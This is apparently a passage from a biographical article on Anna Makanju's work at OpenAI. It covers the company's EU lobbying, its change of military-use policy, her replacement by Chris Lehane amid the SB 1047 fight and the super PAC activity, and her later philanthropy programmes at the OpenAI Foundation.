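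Makanju called the accusation a "lose-lose," because a company that argues against regulation is seen as trying to avoid consequences, and one that argues for it is seen as "trying to pull up the ladder behind you." She answered that OpenAI wanted the burden to fall on the biggest developers, and that startups were multiplying anyway. In June 2024 she also told the Financial Times, as relayed by Computing, that OpenAI was not out to maximize profit.

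She was right that no position would have satisfied every critic. But the growth of startups is poor evidence, because there was no licensing regime to keep anyone out. The point about profit is weaker still. OpenAI had a nonprofit board and a cap on investors' returns, but it needed billions from those investors for computing power, and costly rules would have made the money harder to raise. People who sincerely believe that their company's success will benefit humanity also have another reason to resist a law that would slow the company down.

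OpenAI's lobbying in the EU does not fit well with the claim that it wanted regulation to keep smaller competitors out, because it asked for lighter rules that would have benefited them too. One partial exception is its version of Article 4c, which required providers to look for misuse and act on it. That is easier for a company that runs its model on its own servers and can monitor customers than for one that gives its model away for download.

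The charge that OpenAI weakened the law fits the facts much better, and it also counts against Makanju's main defense. She said in 2024 that the burden should fall on companies rich enough to build the largest models. But in 2022 OpenAI had argued that the risk lay in particular uses, an approach that would have moved the strictest duties toward its customers, many of them smaller firms. OpenAI later supported the foundation-model category, which is closer to her principle, but by then the alternative was something stricter.

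The dates make the charge of hypocrisy weaker than TIME's headline suggests. OpenAI sent the paper before ChatGPT existed, and its views could have changed by the following May. Even so, the regulation it endorsed in 2023 applied mostly to models that nobody had released, and it tried to narrow the law that would have covered its existing products. Someone who believed that the worst dangers lay in future models might have taken the same positions. A binding law aimed at those models would have been a better test of OpenAI's sincerity, and in 2024 OpenAI opposed one, California's SB 1047.

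### Work with the Pentagon

In the white paper, OpenAI had cited its usage policies as evidence that it kept customers away from dangerous applications. In January 2024 it rewrote one of those policies and removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses. Makanju explained the change in an interview at Davos on January 16, which Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). She said OpenAI was developing open-source cybersecurity software with the Defense Department and taking part in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for programs that find and fix security flaws. It had also held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

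Makanju said many people had read the old rule, "essentially a blanket prohibition on military," as forbidding such projects, and she presented the change as part of a general update. OpenAI still banned using its tools to develop weapons, harm people or destroy property. A spokesperson quoted by NBC San Diego said the ban also covered surveillance of communications.

According to The Washington Times (2024), however, OpenAI rewrote its rules amid confusion over whether its Defense Department projects broke them. The dates lend this some support. DARPA had announced its contest the year before, so OpenAI had probably planned the work, and may have started it, while the ban was in force.

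Few people would object to the projects Makanju named, but the new policy was broader. It seemed to allow other military work, such as logistics, as long as it didn't involve weapons or harm. OpenAI also didn't need anyone's permission to make the change. If the ban had been law, legislators would have had to repeal it in public.

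## Her replacement by Chris Lehane and her later work

Chris Lehane began consulting for OpenAI around the spring of 2023, while Makanju was guiding Altman through Washington. He had earlier worked in Bill Clinton's White House, where, according to Lapowsky, he coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" for the Clintons' opponents. He was press secretary for Al Gore's 2000 presidential campaign and co-wrote a 2012 book on damage control, which includes the commandment "Respond with Overwhelming Force." He then ran policy and communications at Airbnb, where he helped the company fend off local housing rules. Later he joined a cryptocurrency investment firm, Haun Ventures, and set up Fairshake, a super PAC that worked to defeat candidates hostile to crypto in 2024. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not give to candidates.

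Lehane knew Altman slightly from Y Combinator, the startup program that Altman once ran and that had backed Airbnb. In Albergotti's *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election* (2024), Lehane recalls contacting Altman after ChatGPT became popular and comparing him to a long-shot presidential candidate who suddenly wins the nomination. Such a candidate becomes famous before anyone knows what he stands for. Makanju was already working on that problem with officials, but Lehane was thinking of the wider public.

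In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and he was chief executive again within a week. Lehane was at his side throughout and helped engineer his return, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"*. Makanju's role that week is unclear.

### From colleague to successor

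By April 2024, Lehane was OpenAI's vice president of public works. He was to work closely with Makanju, who still led the company's dealings with policymakers. She told Axios that the leadership crisis had left OpenAI "very tightly collaborative."

Lehane described his job as reaching people other than elected officials, and he wanted to ask what AI would do for a classroom, for health care or for science. In the same article, Makanju said that most of the Fortune 500 used OpenAI's tools and asked how every charity or agency serving poorer people could use them too. Four months later they had roughly swapped roles, with Lehane taking over work with officials and Makanju taking on work with charities and clinics.

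That August OpenAI made Lehane vice president of global policy. He was also a member of the executive team, according to *OpenAI Names Political Veteran Lehane as Head of Global Policy*, a Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat. He later became chief global affairs officer, a higher rank than Makanju held when she did the job. Makanju became vice president of global impact.

A former OpenAI employee told Lapowsky that the company had moved Makanju involuntarily, to what the employee called a less prominent role. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. The employee spoke anonymously and was plainly unhappy about Lehane's influence, and nobody else has confirmed the story on the record. The claim that the role was less prominent is easier to believe than the claim that the move was involuntary, because the new post took her away from legislation just as it was becoming one of OpenAI's biggest problems,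 but that does not show whether she objected.

Makanju has given no public account of the change. The closest she has come is a general remark to Stanford Law School about her unplanned career: "I just always did what seemed interesting and valuable and hopefully beneficial." That would fit a move she wanted, but a tactful person might also say it about an unwanted one. She stayed at OpenAI for about another 20 months, which makes an angry break unlikely.

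OpenAI has not explained why it wanted Lehane in the job. Lapowsky thinks the timing was hardly a coincidence, since Lehane was an experienced crisis communicator and the company was coming under heavier scrutiny. His part in Altman's return must have helped him too. The change also made practical sense, because Makanju's experience was in diplomacy and the executive branch, while the most urgent bill that summer was in Sacramento, where Lehane was a friend of the governor. Party politics explains little, because both of them came from Democratic administrations and the 2024 election was more than two months away.

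### Whether OpenAI's stance changed with her

Lehane's message differed from Makanju's. In January 2024 she wanted a safety regime that included every country, and she expected China to take part. By October Lehane was telling Albergotti that the main question was whether "democratic AI" would prevail over "autocratic AI." He pictured the world as a set of circles around the United States, with its intelligence allies closest and NATO next. Farther out were "swing states" in Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere that would have to choose between the United States and China.

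Lehane also wanted different things from government than Makanju, who had talked mostly about guardrails. He estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2030, and proposed a national policy on transmission lines and special economic zones where energy projects could move faster. He still praised Altman for having asked Congress for regulation, and called it a sign of character.

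But OpenAI had started talking about infrastructure before Lehane replaced Makanju. In April, while she was still in charge of global affairs, he compared AI to the public works of the New Deal and said that if OpenAI succeeded, democratic societies would too.

#### SB 1047

The best test of the claim is SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety plans and hire outside auditors, and let the attorney general sue developers whose violations caused serious harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, the month Lehane took over. OpenAI opposed the bill and reportedly paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices while it pressed Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

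Some longtime staff were surprised because they saw the bill as fairly light. In early September a group of them signed an open letter asking Newsom to approve it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told employees to sign if they wanted to. The former employee who described Makanju's move told Lapowsky that the policy team had become "just like a bulldog, attacking bills that people actually supported."

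OpenAI says that it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took the policy job. If so, its opposition began while Makanju held that job, and Lehane's appointment cannot have caused it. But Lehane had already been a vice president for months and an adviser for longer, so he could have influenced the decision without having the title. No public record shows whether he did, whether Makanju agreed with the decision, or whether colleagues made it without her.

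OpenAI had not welcomed binding rules before August 2024, so it did not change its mind about regulation that month. It had worked to narrow the EU AI Act in 2022, and no legislature had turned its 2023 licensing proposal into a bill.

#### Tactics

The change in tactics is much clearer. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit company, and several nonprofits objected. One was Encode, a small AI safety group, which filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the plan. OpenAI answered with subpoenas. A sheriff's deputy went to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, to deliver a subpoena for his communications with Musk, including any about SB 53, a new California safety bill that Encode supported. Calvin called it an attempt to intimidate the bill's advocates and denied that Musk funded his group. Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation,"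 and OpenAI told Lapowsky that its lawyers, not Lehane, were responsible for them.

In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lehane helped design it on the model of Fairshake. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill. Bores thought the group had announced its campaign against him so early to scare other lawmakers.

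Nothing comparable happened under Makanju. She had less reason for it, since few legislators in 2023 had a bill that would have bound OpenAI, and it is easier for a company to be friendly when nobody is threatening its plans. But Lehane did not have to respond to a flood of state bills by helping to design a super PAC. He had already used that method for crypto, so the choice of person seems to have mattered.

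The same former employee said that Lehane's growing influence contributed to some safety-focused staff leaving. Tom Cunningham, an economist, wrote in his farewell message that OpenAI's economic research team was turning into an advocacy arm. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous and credited Lehane with pushing to hire Aaron Chatterji, a former Biden administration economist, as chief economist. Lehane made light of the departures, telling Albergotti that "the exodus has been in and not out" because the company had grown from about 700 people to almost 2,000 in a year.

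By 2026 OpenAI was supporting some state laws. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Lehane describes a plan he calls "reverse federalism," in which large states pass matching laws that add up to a national standard while Congress is deadlocked. California and New York had passed such laws in late 2025. These laws, SB 53 and a rewritten RAISE Act, rely on transparency and reporting and largely follow OpenAI's preferences. Calvin says the company weakened both. In the spring, however, it endorsed an Illinois bill that also required outside audits, as SB 1047 had. Calvin had expected OpenAI to fight the audits and said its approach looked like "a deliberate reset." On June 1, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said it supported "thoughtful regulation," had given no money to super PACs or candidates, and let no outside political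 group speak for it. It said Brockman had donated in a personal capacity. It also said it had no visibility into Leading the Future's operations, which is odd because its own head of global affairs was reportedly giving the group informal advice. According to Yildirim's *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (2026), Brockman reportedly decided in the autumn not to complete the $50 million donation that he and his wife had promised.

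### The global impact post

Makanju's new job involved getting OpenAI's tools to organizations that serve poor people. The project most clearly connected with her is FarmerChat, an advice app from the nonprofit Digital Green. It runs on a small OpenAI model that Digital Green has adapted to farming questions, which keeps the cost per answer low. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* reports more than a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil. It quotes Makanju, under her old job title, on how the app helps advisers who visit small farms in India tell farmers what to grow and how to protect their crops from drought and disease.

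The Agency Fund's *AI for global development* also lists Digital Green among seven organizations in a yearlong accelerator that OpenAI supported with the Center for Global Development and others. OpenAI expanded a similar program in India in June 2025. Telangana Today's *OpenAI announces its global ‘AI for Impact Accelerator Programme’ in India* (2025) reports that 11 nonprofits received credits for using OpenAI's models, which brought the program's technical grants to $150,000. That is a very small sum for OpenAI, and credits cost a company less than their face value.

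In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed a larger sum, $50 million in funding and technology, to help primary care in 1,000 African clinics, a project they called *Horizon 1000* (2026). The project fits Makanju's job description, but it is unclear how far she shaped it or the accelerators. OpenAI announced it under the heading "Global Affairs," which it also uses for policy statements. Helping clinics also earns goodwill from governments, so her new work was still partly connected to her old job.

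### At the OpenAI Foundation

In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, announced that Makanju would join it in mid-April as head of AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy. The Foundation had money to spend because OpenAI had completed its restructuring the previous autumn, after a fight in which the company subpoenaed its critics. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor said the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. Its other programs cover diseases, jobs, and what it calls AI resilience, or preparation for the dangers of more capable AI. The Foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently, but it also oversees OpenAI, Makanju's previous employer.

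Her program works with nonprofits, universities, community groups and other philanthropies. She argues that organizations providing local services have usually been among the last to benefit from a new technology, and that giving them the tools is not enough without money and technical help. Makanju, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, sets three priorities:

- using AI in essential services where it can improve access and results
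- giving civil society organizations the tools, expertise and support to adopt it responsibly
- building shared infrastructure, so that one group's working tools and lessons are available to the rest

#### Hepatitis C

The first commitment, announced on August 13, 2026, was $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, an American alliance of health organizations. The Coalition will use the money to get existing treatments to people who lack them, starting with hepatitis C, a viral liver infection. A highly effective cure has been available for more than a decade, but by Makanju's figures two-thirds of infected Americans remain untreated. The aim is to at least double cure rates in eight states and localities within two years. Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation* lists the first four as Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts, with the others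 to follow within six months.

The software would do mostly clerical work. It would gather a patient's records, identify people who dropped out of care, and help a short-staffed clinic decide whom to call first. The Coalition wants to use the same methods later for HIV prevention and some curable cancers.

This is a sensible use of AI, but lost patients are only part of the problem. People who have never been tested have no result in their records for the software to find. Insurance rules can also delay treatment. Stateline's *More states nix barriers to hepatitis C cure* (2026) reports that 14 states still require most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, to get approval before treatment. Alabama is one of them, so a clinic there could find a patient quickly and then have to wait for an insurer. A federal audit found that only 23% of Medicaid patients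 with the infection got treatment within six months of testing in 2023 and 2024. If the chosen states start near that level, doubling it would be a large gain, but more than half of those patients would still not be treated within six months.

#### Farmers and cities

Makanju's team followed this with $60 million for weather and crop-disease forecasts. Traditional forecasting needs supercomputers that many poorer countries cannot afford, while AI models can often match its accuracy with far less computing power. Researchers can also train them to predict what a farmer most needs to know, such as the day the rains will properly begin. A farmer who mistakes an early shower for the monsoon may plant too soon and lose the crop.

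OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* describes a chain of six organizations. The University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, will help national weather agencies make the forecasts. Others will deliver them by phone, including Digital Green and Precision Development, which had also been in the earlier accelerator. The goal is to reach 100 million farmers in Asia and East Africa in three years, at about 60 cents each. FarmerChat had 2.1 million users, so success depends on governments delivering most of the messages. The Foundation cites randomized trials in which farmers who got timely forecasts made different decisions, some of which raised their incomes, but says the systems still need independent testing in each country.

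In October the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation opened a $50 million program for nonprofits that help city governments use AI, with grants of $500,000 to $2 million. The program grew out of a 2023 meeting of more than 40 civic leaders, which Rockefeller and OpenAI organized when Makanju was running the company's outreach. "AI can help them reach residents faster," she said of the cities.

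The Foundation also made grants that month through a fund it had started before she arrived. *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that share $50 million and may use any company's AI, or none. That freedom matters because a foundation tied to an AI developer could easily use its grants to win the developer customers. The hepatitis announcement does not say whose software the clinics will use.

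None of the new programs has published results. The OpenAI Foundation's list of announcements in early November included nothing on hepatitis C cure rates, which is unsurprising less than three months after the launch. Applications for the city grants closed on November 29, and the Coalition has until mid-February 2027 to name its other four states and localities.
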